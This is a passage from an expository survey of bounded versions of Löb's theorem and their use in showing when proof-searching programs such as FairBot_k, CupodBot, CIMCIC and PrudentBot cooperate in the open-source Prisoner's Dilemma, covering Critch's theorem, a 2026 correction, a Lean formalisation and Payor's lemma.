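A proof of ψ with at most m symbols should then yield a proof of S that is longer, but still within k, so FairBot_k would find it. The example used m = Ackermann(10) and k = Ackermann(20), two values of an extremely fast-growing function, so the gap between the limits was vast. The contributors acknowledged that a full proof would have to track the length of every step, and that doing so would determine how large the limits must be. Until someone did this, the argument was only a plausible plan. In *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch recalls that several people expected bounded agents to cooperate, but that he had never seen a satisfactory proof. He was a little suspicious, since some claims are hard to write up because they are false.

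### What the 2021 note covers

In April 2021 Barasz and colleagues revised their preprint and commented that "bounded analogues of these results have yet to be proved". This contradicts the 2014 assurance that all the theorems would hold for bounded agents. Read literally, the comment covers every theorem in the paper, even though Critch had published an argument for bounded FairBots in 2016.

The theorems depend to different degrees on allowing proofs of any length. FairBot remains unexploitable when its search is limited to proofs of at most k symbols, because these are still proofs, and a sound theory proves only truths. Showing that two FairBots still cooperate requires a bounded form of Löb's theorem. Showing that PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot or with its own copy requires that too, as well as a short enough proof that another program's search fails. The paper's general results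 about agents defined by provability use the laws of GL, which hold for □ but not automatically for □_k, because joining two proofs of at most k symbols can produce a proof longer than k symbols.

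## 2016 to 2026: Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length

Completing the planned proof that two copies of FairBot_k cooperate required tracking the length of every step. Critch did this in a preprint posted in February 2016 and revised until August. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2019), presents the result as a form of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources, such as theorem provers and software that verifies other programs.

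### The theorem

Let p(k) be a formula with one free variable k, and let f be a computable function that gives a budget f(k) for each k. The theorem is:

If T ⊢ "for all k, □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k)", and f grows fast enough, then there is a number k̂ such that T ⊢ "for all k > k̂, p(k)".

For two copies of FairBot_k, p(k) is the sentence "FairBot_k cooperates with its copy" and f(k) is k. The program's code implies that it cooperates if p(k) has a proof within its budget, and a single argument shows this for every k. By the theorem, T proves that the copies cooperate for every k above k̂. This proof has a fixed length, and substituting the numeral for a particular k adds some multiple of log k symbols. Once k is large enough, the resulting proof fits within k symbols, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

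How fast f must grow depends on how many symbols T needs to check a proof. Let e(n) be a number of symbols that is always enough for T to prove □ₙφ when φ has a proof of at most n symbols. For every constant c, f(k) must exceed e(c · log k) for all sufficiently large k. If e(n) is 10n, for example, f has to outgrow every multiple of log k. The functions k, √k and (log k)² all do this, but 50 · log k does not. The logarithm appears because every sentence that mentions k contains the numeral for k, whose length is roughly proportional to log k.

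Löb's original theorem is the special case where p is a sentence φ that doesn't mention k. Every proof of φ fits within f(k) for some k, so "for all k, □_{f(k)} φ → φ" is equivalent to □φ → φ.

### Why p needs a parameter

For k = 1,000,000, T proves □_k φ → φ for every sentence φ, even ⊥. A simpler theorem about one sentence and one bound on proof length, such as "if T proves □_k φ → φ for k = 1,000,000, then T proves φ", is therefore false.

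Contributors to the online discussion had concluded that a bounded theorem must also limit the length of the proof of the implication. Critch's theorem does this with the parameter k. Its hypothesis is that a single proof covers all values of k, so the implication for any particular k has a proof only slightly longer than that one. Suppose the general proof has 10,000 symbols and every doubling of k adds 100. The implication then takes about 12,000 symbols when k is a million and about 14,000 when k is a trillion, so a millionfold increase in the budget lengthens the proof by about a sixth.

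This also explains how T can prove both □_k S → S and □_k ¬S → ¬S for each k without contradiction, where S is the sentence that FairBot_k cooperates with its copy. The program's code gives a single proof of the first implication that covers every k. The second needs a separate proof for each k, because if a single proof covered every k, T would prove both S and ¬S for large k.

Using a parameter means we learn nothing about small k. To know what happens with a budget of a million symbols, we have to know whether k̂ is below a million.

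### What the proof system must be able to do

The theorem isn't specific to PA. It assumes four things about the proof system:

- It can express every computable function.
- It can write the number k with at most some multiple of log k symbols.
- It lets a proof introduce abbreviations for long expressions.
- It can check its own proofs at a bounded cost.

PA satisfies the first assumption, and binary numerals satisfy the second. The fourth assumption, bounded inner necessitation, is the hardest to establish. It requires that if φ has a proof of at most n symbols, then T has a proof of □ₙφ with at most e(n) symbols. T must also prove this general fact about itself. According to Duclaux and colleagues' account of the assumptions behind the 2019 theorem, e(n) is at most a constant times n.

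### The derivability conditions with lengths attached

The proof needs a version of each derivability condition that records how many symbols the step adds. It also needs a condition for passing from a general statement to its instances, which we can ignore when proofs can be any length.

| Condition | Version with lengths |
|---|---|
| Necessitation | if ⊢ₙ φ, then T ⊢ □ₙφ |
| Instantiation | T ⊢ □ₙ(for all k, φ(k)) → (for all k, □_{n + c·log k} φ(k)) |
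| Distribution | T ⊢ □_a(φ → χ) → (□_b φ → □_{a+b+d} χ) |
| Inner necessitation | T ⊢ □ₙφ → □_{e(n)} □ₙφ |

In the second row, c is a constant that depends on φ, and the extra symbols are for writing the numeral for k wherever it occurs. In the third row, d is the length added by writing one more line, χ, after the two given proofs. These additions are small, but e(n) in the last row may be much larger than n.

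### The diagonal lemma with a parameter

Löb's proof uses a sentence ψ that is equivalent to □ψ → φ. Critch needs a family of such sentences, one for each k, and a single proof of all the equivalences. Applying the ordinary diagonal lemma separately to each k would produce infinitely many unrelated proofs, with no general bound on their lengths.

The parametric version of the lemma is that, for every formula G(x, k), there is a formula ψ(k) such that

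T ⊢ for all k, ψ(k) ↔ G(⌜ψ(k)⌝, k).

Here ⌜ψ(k)⌝ is the code of the sentence we get by writing the numeral for k into ψ. To construct ψ, let s(x, k) be the code of the sentence we get from the formula with code x by replacing its first variable with the numeral for x and its second with the numeral for k. Let t be the code of the formula G(s(x, k), k), and let ψ(k) be G(s(t, k), k). By the definition of s, s(t, k) is the code of ψ(k), and T can prove this for all k at once.

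### The proof

We first use the growth condition on f to choose a computable function g that outgrows every multiple of log k while keeping h(k) = e(g(k)) well below f(k). For example, if f(k) = k and e(n) = 10n, we could take g(k) = √k.

We then apply the lemma to the formula "if the sentence with code x has a proof of at most g(k) symbols, then p(k)". Below, L stands for any quantity a + c · log k, where the constants a and c can differ from line to line.

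| Line | What T proves for every k | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ(k) ↔ (□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k)) | diagonal lemma with a parameter |
| 2 | □_L (ψ(k) → (□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k))) | necessitation and instantiation, applied to 1 |
| 3 | □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → □_{g(k)+L} (□_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k)) | distribution, applied to 2 |
| 4 | □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → □_{h(k)} □_{g(k)} ψ(k) | **bounded inner necessitation** |
| 5 | □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → □_{g(k)+h(k)+L} p(k) | distribution, applied to 3 and 4 |
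| 6 | if k > k̂, then g(k) + h(k) + L < f(k) | **growth of f** |
| 7 | if k > k̂, then □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → □_{f(k)} p(k) | from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k) | the assumption |
| 9 | if k > k̂, then □_{g(k)} ψ(k) → p(k) | from 7 and 8 |
| 10 | if k > k̂, then ψ(k) | from 1 and 9 |
| 11 | if k > k̂, then □_L ψ(k) | necessitation and instantiation, applied to 10 |
| 12 | if k > k̂, then □_{g(k)} ψ(k) | from 11, because L < g(k) for large k |
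| 13 | if k > k̂, then p(k) | from 9 and 12 |

Line 12 may require a larger k̂ than line 6 does, in which case we use the larger one throughout.

The proof has the same structure as Löb's, and ψ(k) is the sentence proposed in the online discussion, with g(k) in place of the smaller limit m. The proof of p(k) described in line 5 consists of a proof of ψ(k) with at most g(k) symbols, a proof with at most h(k) symbols that this first proof exists, and some connecting steps. In line 6, the total length must be at most f(k), because otherwise the assumption in line 8 would not apply.

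Lines 6 and 12 determine how large k̂ has to be. Line 6 requires g(k) to be small enough that T can check a proof of that length within the budget, while line 12 requires g(k) to be at least the length of the proof of ψ(k). That length is the length of the proof of line 10 plus the length added by substituting k.

As an example with invented numbers, let f(k) be k and e(n) be 10n, and suppose the proof of ψ(k) takes 10,000 symbols plus 100 · log k. If g(k) is k/20, then h(k) is k/2, and line 6 holds by a wide margin. Line 12 requires that 10,000 + 100 · log k be less than k/20, which is true once k is above about 236,000. When checking takes so little work, the threshold is only a modest multiple of the length of the fixed proof. The gap between the two limits can therefore be far smaller than in the online example, which used values of Ackermann's function.

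### Could the threshold be an infinite number?

Stevens (2016) wrote *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem* in July, while Critch was still revising the preprint. He allowed that the theorem and its proof might be correct, but doubted that the theorem had the consequences for programs that Critch drew from it.

The axioms of PA hold for the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, but they also hold in structures with additional elements larger than all of these, called nonstandard numbers. No set of first-order axioms can exclude them. Stevens pointed out that an agent that reasons in PA cannot tell which structure it is reasoning about. If k̂ is nonstandard, then p(k) might hold only for values of k that look infinite to us. Two copies of FairBot_k would then need infinitely many steps to discover that they cooperate.

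The objection fails because "there is a number k̂" is a claim about ordinary numbers made outside T, even in the version of the theorem that Stevens quotes. T proves the sentence "for all k > k̂, p(k)", in which a binary numeral names k̂. A sentence has finitely many symbols, so the numeral has finitely many digits and names an ordinary number. Because T proves the sentence, it holds in every structure that satisfies T's axioms, including the ordinary numbers, so p(k) is true for every ordinary k above k̂. The proof that FairBot_k finds is also an ordinary finite proof.

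Stevens would have been right to worry if the theorem had guaranteed only that T proves "there is a k̂ such that, for all k > k̂, p(k)". For example, let p(k) be "if T has a contradiction, it has one with at most k symbols". T proves that some threshold works, since if there is a contradiction we can take its length, and if there is none any number will do. But T can't prove that a million works. If it could, it would also prove that T either is consistent or has a contradiction with at most 1,000,001 symbols. T can rule out the second possibility by checking every string up to that length, so it would prove its own consistency.

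### A gap in the published proof

Nonstandard numbers matter for line 6 because, like every other line, it has to be a theorem of T, and a theorem of T holds in every structure that satisfies T's axioms, including those with nonstandard numbers. T therefore has to prove that g(k) + h(k) + L is less than f(k) for all large k, and it is not enough for the inequality to be true of the standard numbers.

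This is probably the gap that was found ten years later. In July 2026, Levine was using AI systems to compile a list of open problems. While auditing one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis on July 28. Levine doesn't describe the gap, but he later refers to "the internal domination required by Critch's bounded Löb theorem". One function dominates another if it is larger from some point onwards. "Internal" most naturally means that T itself must prove that f dominates the total length of the steps.

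An example shows that some condition of this kind is necessary. Define f as follows:

- f(k) = k if no proof in T with at most k symbols ends in a contradiction.
- f(k) = 0 otherwise.

A program can compute f by a finite search. T is consistent, so f(k) is always k, which grows fast enough. Now let p(k) be ⊥ for every k. T can prove "for all k, □_{f(k)} ⊥ → ⊥" by considering two cases. If f(k) is k, there is no proof of ⊥ with at most k symbols, by the definition of f. If f(k) is 0, there is no proof of ⊥ with at most 0 symbols, because every proof has at least one. So the theorem's hypothesis is true, and if f only had to grow fast in fact, rather than provably in T, T would prove ⊥.

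The theorem doesn't apply because T can't prove that f grows. A proof that f(k) is positive for all large k would be a proof that T is consistent. Like the definition of Rosser's variant of □, the definition of f implicitly involves consistency. If we define the same function as f(k) = k, T can prove that it grows.

FairBot_k uses the simple definition, and g and h can be equally simple. For example, PA easily proves that k eventually exceeds a fixed power of log k. The gap therefore affects the generality of the 2016 theorem more than its main application. Levine's "repaired cooperation argument" is presumably the argument for two copies of FairBot_k based on the corrected theorem. In September 2026, he still listed an open task: to establish internal domination for a specific proof system and a specific coding of proofs, and then to work out an explicit k̂.

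### A machine-checked proof for a concrete system

Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version of the theorem for a concrete system, using Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Their system is PA with two extra constants that stand for the actions "cooperate" and "defect". According to Levine, earlier work by members of the group covered a version in a proof calculus designed for the purpose. The new system uses a standard calculus from an existing Lean library.

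Their version of the theorem takes f(k) to be k:

If T ⊢ "for all k > k₁, □_k φ(k) → φ(k)", then there is a threshold k₂ such that ⊢_k φ(k) for every k > k₂.

The conclusion already includes the last step of the argument about FairBot_k, that the proof fits within the program's budget.

They did not have to assume any of Critch's four conditions. Their system satisfies the first two because it contains PA and uses binary numerals, and they did not need abbreviations. They replaced the fourth condition with a theorem that if φ has a proof of at most n symbols, then □ₙφ has a proof whose length is at most a degree-16 polynomial in n. They also showed that this holds in every model of the axioms, with one bound for all k, so the system can prove it about itself.

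A polynomial bound of degree 16 is enough because we only need to check short proofs. In the table above, bounded inner necessitation applies to proofs of at most g(k) symbols, and we can choose g(k) to be a fixed power of log k. Its sixteenth power is then a larger fixed power of log k, which is less than k once k is large enough. The same argument works for any polynomial bound but not for an exponential one. If e(n) were 2ⁿ, then e(c · log k) would be about kᶜ, which is greater than k when c is more than 1.

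The formalisation has about 159,000 lines of Lean, and 96,000 of them prove bounded inner necessitation, the theorem about checking. An earlier stage of 23,000 lines had defined the system and proved the bounded Löb theorem assuming bounded inner necessitation. The researchers designed the definitions and the main statements, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean checks each step, so the theorem's reliability doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. Readers still have to check that the definitions express what they should. The researchers list ten that matter, including those of proof length and □_k.

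The exponent 16 applies to a particular definition of proof length. A proof in this system is a tree whose nodes each contain a list of formulas. Its length is the total number of symbols at all the nodes, plus the symbols in certain terms, so a formula carried through a hundred nodes counts a hundred times. Another way of counting might give a different exponent.

### What the theorem guarantees at practical budgets

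The theorem proves that a threshold exists but doesn't give its value, and Duclaux and colleagues did not calculate one. They show that the code of FairBot_k implies the hypothesis by using Gödel's completeness theorem, by which every sentence that holds in all structures satisfying the axioms has a proof. The completeness theorem doesn't show how long that proof is.

To illustrate the size of the threshold, suppose checking a proof of n symbols takes exactly n¹⁶ symbols, and ignore all other contributions to length. The proof that T has to check mentions k, so it can't be much shorter than log k. So k must at least satisfy (log₂ k)¹⁶ < k.

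| Budget k | (log₂ k)¹⁶ |
|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| 10¹² | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 2⁶⁴ ≈ 2 × 10¹⁹ | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 2¹⁰⁸ ≈ 3.2 × 10³² | 3.4 × 10³² |
| 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10³⁸ | 5 × 10³³ |

The power of the logarithm falls below k only near k = 2¹⁰⁸. This is the mildest case, because g has to outgrow every multiple of log k. If g(k) is (log₂ k)², we need (log₂ k)³² to be less than k, which is true only above k = 2²⁵⁶.

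The fixed part of the proof raises the threshold further. In the earlier example, where the proof of ψ(k) has 10,000 + 100 · log k symbols, changing the allowance for checking from 10n to n¹⁶ raises the threshold from about 236,000 to about 3 × 10⁷². The argument therefore gives no guarantee at any budget that a computer could use.

FairBot_k may still cooperate with its copy at those budgets. The degree of 16 is only an upper bound on the work needed for checking, and there was no need to make it as small as possible. Friedman thought the true amount was probably close to n. If so, the threshold could be closer to the first of our two invented values than to the second. There might also be shorter proofs that don't follow Löb's argument. But a proof contains the sentence it proves, so two copies certainly defect if the budget is smaller than the sentence they are trying to prove.

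A very high threshold would be a problem even though the proof that the programs need is much shorter than k. Against an opponent that defects, there is no proof to find, so a program with a budget of 2¹⁰⁸ would have to use all of it before it could defect in return. If there were a proof, a program that tried short proofs first could stop as soon as it found one, and might never use most of the budget.

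### Levine's question about the least overhead

The first open problem on Levine's list is to find a quantitative form of Löb's theorem that doesn't use a parameter. As in the original theorem, □ puts no limit on proof length, but we count the symbols in T's own proofs. Suppose □φ → φ has a proof of at most k symbols. The most symbols that the shortest proof of φ might need is then a function F of k and the length of φ.

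F can't be much smaller than k. Adding a few lines to any proof of φ gives a proof of □φ → φ, so for a sentence with no short proof, the hypothesis may need a proof nearly as long as the conclusion's.

Löb's thirteen-line derivation suggests an upper bound. Most of its lines depend on the length of φ but not on how we proved □φ → φ. The exception is line 12, which turns a proof of ψ into a proof of □ψ. The proof of ψ contains the given proof of □φ → φ, so it has at least about k symbols, and T has to check all of them. If the proofs that do this checking have polynomial length, then F should be at most polynomial too. With the degree-16 bound, F would be at most roughly (k + |φ|)¹⁶ times an unknown constant, where |φ| is the length of φ.

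Levine wants a polynomial bound with explicit constants for one standard system. With it, we could count the symbols in a proof of □φ → φ and calculate a number of symbols that is certain to be enough for a proof of φ.

He also suggests starting with an experiment in which a program searches for proofs in a weak system and records the smallest k at which two specific agents cooperate. Repeating this for a family of agents might show whether this threshold grows polynomially with the length of their code. But the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with k, so the experiment is feasible only if the system and the agents are simple enough that the agents cooperate at very small k.

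## 2019 to 2026: which bounded programs cooperate, and where failed searches block the answer

Two copies of FairBot_k both cooperate when k is large enough, because by the bounded form of Löb's theorem each can prove that the other cooperates. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the copies would do, all of them at first either expected both to defect or gave an invalid argument for cooperation. Defection seems likely because each program appears to have to wait for the other until both run out of budget.

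### Different code and different budgets

Two programmers working separately will write different code and choose different budgets, so one program's budget may be too small for any sentence about the other. Suppose FairBot_m has a budget of 1,000 symbols, and its opponent is FairBot_n, where n has 2,000 binary digits and no shorter description. Every sentence about the opponent has to name n, which takes more than 1,000 symbols, so FairBot_m cannot find a proof of any such sentence.

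Critch's solution is to let the budget grow with the length of the opponent's code. Let G be an increasing function and let ℓ be the number of symbols in the opponent's code. A program A_k is G-fair if T proves that A_k cooperates whenever

□_{k + G(ℓ)} (the opponent cooperates with A_k).

FairBot_k becomes G-fair if we raise its budget to k + G(ℓ). CooperateBot is also G-fair, because G-fairness requires a program to cooperate in certain cases but never to defect. CliqueBot is not G-fair, because it defects against any program whose code differs from its own, even one that provably cooperates with it.

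Critch's robust cooperation theorem is:

If G grows fast enough, then for any G-fair programs A_k and B_k there is a number r such that A_m and B_n cooperate with each other whenever m and n are both greater than r.

How fast G must grow depends on e(n), the number of symbols T needs to check a proof of n symbols. We choose a function f that outgrows e(c · log k) for every constant c but grows more slowly than k. The condition is G(ℓ) > 6f(2^ℓ), with 2^ℓ because code with ℓ symbols can contain a number of about that size.

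If checking takes a number of symbols proportional to n, we can take f(k) = (log k)². An opponent with 1,000 symbols of code then needs an allowance of about 6 million symbols. With the degree-16 bound, f(k) = (log k)¹⁷ would be enough, and the allowance would be about 6 × 10⁵¹ symbols.

To prove the theorem, let p(k) be the sentence "A_m and B_n cooperate with each other for all m and n greater than k".

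1. Suppose p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, and take any m and n greater than k.
2. Substituting m and n gives a proof that A_m cooperates with B_n. It has at most about 4f(k) + 2 log m + log n symbols.
3. B_n has a budget of n plus G of the length of A_m's code. That code contains m, so it has at least about log m symbols, and G of its length is more than 6f(m). This covers 4f(k) + 2 log m, and n covers the rest. So B_n cooperates.
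4. By the same reasoning, A_m cooperates. So p(k) is true.

T can carry out this argument for all large k at once, so it proves □_{f(k)} p(k) → p(k), and the bounded Löb theorem gives p(k) for every k above some threshold. Nobody has calculated the threshold, either here or in the theorem itself. The correction of July 2026 presumably applies here too, so T must be able to prove that the functions grow as required.

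### Four programs that seem to do the wrong thing

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) compared FairBot_k with three other bounded programs in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*. They call FairBot_k DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", and we call it DupocBot(k) from here on. Each program in the table searches for a proof of at most k symbols.

| Program | Sentence it tries to prove | If it finds a proof | Otherwise |
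|---|---|---|---|
| DupocBot(k) | the opponent cooperates with me | cooperates | defects |
| CupodBot(k) | the opponent defects against me | defects | cooperates |
| CIMCIC(k) | if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates | cooperates | defects |
| DIMCID(k) | if I cooperate, the opponent defects | defects | cooperates |

The limit on proof length can change the outcome even against a trivial opponent. CupodBot(10) cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into 10 characters. CupodBot(10⁹) defects, since a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, should be more than enough for such a proof.

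CupodBot is the bounded form of the generous-sounding program described earlier. Two copies of it still defect against each other for large k, but if T is sound, CupodBot never defects against a program that cooperates. When Critch and colleagues asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two copies of DupocBot would do, about 95% guessed that they would defect.

Two copies of CIMCIC cooperate for large k, although they might seem to be in a standoff, with each prepared to cooperate only if the other does. CIMCIC also cooperates with DupocBot. Adding a few lines to a proof that both programs cooperate turns it into a proof of the sentence CIMCIC needs. If those lines take c symbols and k is greater than 2c, any proof of mutual cooperation with at most k/2 symbols can be extended this way within the k-symbol limit. The bounded Löb theorem then applies with f(k) =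 k/2.

The programs can also be randomized. One version of DupocBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q, and cooperates with probability q if it finds one. For large k and q of at least 0.5, the probability that two copies both cooperate is at least 2q − 1. If q is 0.9, this probability is at least 80%, and it is 81% if their random choices are independent.

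The results don't depend on the order in which a program tries proofs. A program that tried the right proof first would stop within a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjectured that two copies of DupocBot could cooperate on an ordinary computer if they used a heuristic search.

The 2022 paper also lists ten open problems. Three concern the outcome between a particular pair of programs: DupocBot and CupodBot, CupodBot and CIMCIC, and DupocBot and DIMCID. Another is whether PrudentBot has a bounded version. Others involve finding laws of provability that keep track of proof length, and writing a program that calculates the budget each search needs. Duclaux and colleagues addressed the first four.

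### A symmetry that decides DupocBot against CupodBot

Critch and colleagues conjectured that DupocBot defects against CupodBot and CupodBot cooperates. The two programs look like mirror images, with cooperation and defection exchanged, and true mirror images would have to make opposite moves against each other. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it would be the one to defect. Critch and colleagues pointed out that this argument is flawed, because exchanging the two actions in the programs doesn't exchange them in the proof system.

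Duclaux and colleagues built their proof system by adding two constants to PA, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Swapping the constants throughout a proof gives another proof with the same number of symbols.

If a sentence named CupodBot by an ordinary numeral for its code, swapping the two constants would not change the numeral, so the new sentence would still be about CupodBot. The researchers therefore built names that contain the constants, so that the swap turns a program's name into the name of its mirror image.

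The outcome now follows:

1. DupocBot tries to prove "CupodBot cooperates with DupocBot". CupodBot tries to prove "DupocBot defects against CupodBot".
2. Swapping the actions turns each sentence into the other. Both programs have budget k, so either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, DupocBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. This is impossible because T proves only truths.
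4. So both fail. DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

This holds at every budget. Each program searches for a proof of a true sentence and never finds one within its budget. The argument relies on the exact symmetry of the system. If proofs about one action were a few symbols longer than proofs about the other, one search might succeed while the other fails, and the outcome could be different.

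### DIMCID always defects

One exercise in the 2022 paper, marked as easy, is to work out what DIMCID does against CooperateBot. The published answer is that both cooperate. This seems right, because CooperateBot never defects, so DIMCID's cooperation would not lead to defection.

But "if I cooperate, the opponent defects" is an ordinary logical conditional, which is true whenever its first part is false. A proof that DIMCID defects therefore needs only a few more symbols to become a proof of "if DIMCID cooperates, the opponent defects". If the first proof fits within a budget slightly smaller than DIMCID's, DIMCID finds the second and defects. It follows by the bounded Löb theorem that DIMCID defects for all large k. The argument doesn't depend on the opponent, so Duclaux and colleagues conclude that this holds for every opponent, which refutes the published answer.

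CIMCIC avoids this problem. A short proof that CIMCIC defects would also make its conditional provable, but CIMCIC would then cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be false. Since T is sound, no such short proof exists.

The refutation also settles the open problem about DupocBot and DIMCID. For large k, DIMCID defects, so there is no proof that it cooperates, and DupocBot therefore defects too.

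### Proving that a search has failed

Duclaux and colleagues compared twelve programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and CIMCIC. They determined the outcome for 69 of the 78 possible pairs, which include each program against its own copy. Some of these results hold at every budget, and others hold only above a threshold they did not compute. Each of the nine undecided pairs contains DupocBot or CIMCIC, both of which need a proof before they cooperate.

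Failed searches are the difficulty, because T can confirm a successful search with a short proof, by checking the proof that was found, but has no obvious shortcut for confirming a failed one.

T can't always prove within k symbols that a search with budget k has failed, as a program called AntiBot shows. AntiBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that it defects against its own copy, then cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A proof within the budget would make AntiBot cooperate, so T would have proved something false. The search therefore fails and AntiBot defects, which makes "AntiBot defects against its copy" a true sentence with no proof of at most k symbols. It is essentially a program version of the sentence δₖ, "I have no proof in T with at most k symbols".

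DupocBot's match against CupodBot is another example. DupocBot defects because its search fails. CupodBot searches for a proof that DupocBot defects, but no such proof fits within CupodBot's budget, however large that budget is.

AntiBot's behaviour is contrived, but the same problem affects a much simpler program. CupodTrollBot(k) defects if it finds a proof that its opponent's code is identical to CupodBot(k)'s, and otherwise cooperates. DupocBot's code is different, so no such proof exists, and CupodTrollBot cooperates with DupocBot at every budget.

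DupocBot will cooperate only if it can prove within k symbols that its opponent will cooperate. Proving that the two programs have different code is easy. But this doesn't immediately show that CupodTrollBot's search fails, because an inconsistent T would also prove that the codes are identical. To rule this out, T has to prove that it has no contradiction of about k symbols.

Duclaux and colleagues showed that a proof within DupocBot's budget would give a proof of

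Con_T(k − O(log k)) with at most k + O((log k)²) symbols,

where O(log k) stands for a quantity that is at most some multiple of log k. Conversely, if T could prove Con_T(n) for an n slightly larger than k, using slightly fewer than k symbols, DupocBot would have the proof it needs. So the outcome depends on whether T can prove Con_T(n) in about n symbols. Pudlák's upper and lower bounds don't settle this. If it can, both programs cooperate; if not, DupocBot defects against a program that cooperates with it.

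The other undecided pairs are similar. For example, DBot simulates its opponent's match against DefectBot and makes the opposite move. DupocBot defects against DefectBot, so DBot cooperates with DupocBot. To prove that DBot cooperates, DupocBot has to prove that its own search finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates.

The outcome of CupodBot against CIMCIC, the remaining match on the 2022 list, depends on whether each program finds the proof it searches for. If CIMCIC finds its proof, both programs cooperate. If it doesn't, and CupodBot finds a proof that CIMCIC defects, both defect. If neither finds a proof, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects. Critch and colleagues identified these three possibilities, and it is still unknown which is correct.

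The problem is severe because both programs have the same budget. If CupodTrollBot has budget k and DupocBot's budget is a large enough polynomial in k, Pudlák's polynomial upper bound implies that DupocBot can prove that CupodTrollBot's search fails. But two programs can't each have a much larger budget than the other.

Duclaux and colleagues tested how much the uncertainty matters for a population of programs. They simulated populations made up of eight of the programs, in which programs with higher payoffs become more common. Two of the 36 pairs of these programs are undecided. If T has no short enough proofs of the failed searches, all 1,000 randomly chosen populations ended in full cooperation. If it does, 959 did, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. Full cooperation was the usual result whether or not T has such proofs, at least for these eight programs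 and the payoffs used in the simulation.

### PrudentBot with a budget

The undecided question matters most for PrudentBot. The version with no limit on proof length used PA to check that its opponent cooperates with it, and the stronger theory PA+1 to check that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

The bounded PrudentBot of Duclaux and colleagues uses one theory T and one budget k for both conditions. Against DupocBot(k), the second condition requires proving, in at most k symbols, that DupocBot(k) finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. This again depends on whether T can prove Con_T(n) in about n symbols. The table lists PrudentBot's move first and holds for large k.

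| Opponent | If proofs of failure don't fit within k | If they do |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | defect, cooperate | defect, cooperate |
| DefectBot | defect, defect | defect, defect |
| DupocBot | defect, defect | cooperate, cooperate |
| CIMCIC | defect, defect | cooperate, cooperate |
| PrudentBot | defect, defect | cooperate, cooperate |
| CupodBot | defect, cooperate | defect, defect |

Duclaux and colleagues say that their construction answers the question of whether a bounded PrudentBot exists. That is true of the program they define, but if proofs of failure don't fit within the budget, it defects against all fourteen programs they tried, including a copy of itself, and so achieves no more cooperation than DefectBot.

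A possible remedy is to replace the original's use of PA+1 by giving the second search a much larger budget than the first. Pudlák's polynomial bound suggests that this could work for two copies, because each would only have to prove that the other's smaller search fails. However, the smaller search would also need a short proof that the larger one succeeds, and nobody appears to have worked this out.

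### Payor's lemma

The proofs of cooperation so far rely on Löb's theorem. James Payor found a related result with a simpler proof:

If T ⊢ □(□φ → φ) → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

Each line below is a theorem of T.

| Line | Theorem of T | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | φ → (□φ → φ) | logically valid |
| 2 | □φ → □(□φ → φ) | necessitation and distribution, applied to 1 |
| 3 | □φ → φ | from 2 and the assumption |
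| 4 | □(□φ → φ) | necessitation, applied to 3 |
| 5 | φ | from 4 and the assumption |

The proof doesn't need the self-referential sentence ψ or inner necessitation, the condition whose bounded version is hardest to establish.

To apply the lemma to bounded proof searches, let φ be the statement "both programs cooperate". Suppose each program searches for a proof of □_m φ → φ that is at most k symbols long, where m is a little less than k, and cooperates if it finds one.

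1. If φ has a proof of at most m symbols, a few more lines give a proof of □_m φ → φ with at most k symbols.
2. Both programs then find such a proof and cooperate, so φ is true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 are themselves a proof of □_m φ → φ. One argument covers all large k, so its length is a constant plus some multiple of log k.
4. For large k this fits within the budget, and both programs cooperate.

Suppose the proof in step 3 has 10,000 + 100 · log k symbols, the same invented figure we used for Löb's argument. It fits within the budget once k is above about 11,400. Löb's argument needed k above about 236,000 if checking a proof takes little computation, and above about 3 × 10⁷² with the degree-16 bound.

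The lemma has a stronger hypothesis than Löb's theorem, so we have to design programs to satisfy it. Two ordinary FairBots also satisfy the hypothesis when there is no limit on proof length, but the natural way to show this uses Löb's theorem.

The bounded programs may also be exploitable. Without a limit on proof length, T proves □φ → φ only if it proves φ, so the opponent does cooperate. With a limit, T proves □_m φ → φ even when φ is false, and the length of the proof is polynomial in m. If m is much smaller than k, a program of this kind will find such a proof against DefectBot and cooperate. If m is close to k, the outcome again depends on whether T can prove Con_T(n) in about n symbols. FairBot doesn't have this problem, because it searches for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and a sound theory can't prove that DefectBot cooperates.

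### Simulating the opponent

Programs can also cooperate without proving anything. Caspar Oesterheld introduced one such program, εGroundedFairBot, in 2019, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer describe it in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025). The program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it runs its opponent's code and cooperates if the simulated opponent does.

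When two copies meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs happens to cooperate immediately. Every program above it in the chain then cooperates too. If ε is 0.05, the chain contains 20 programs on average. The two copies halt with probability 1 and always cooperate.

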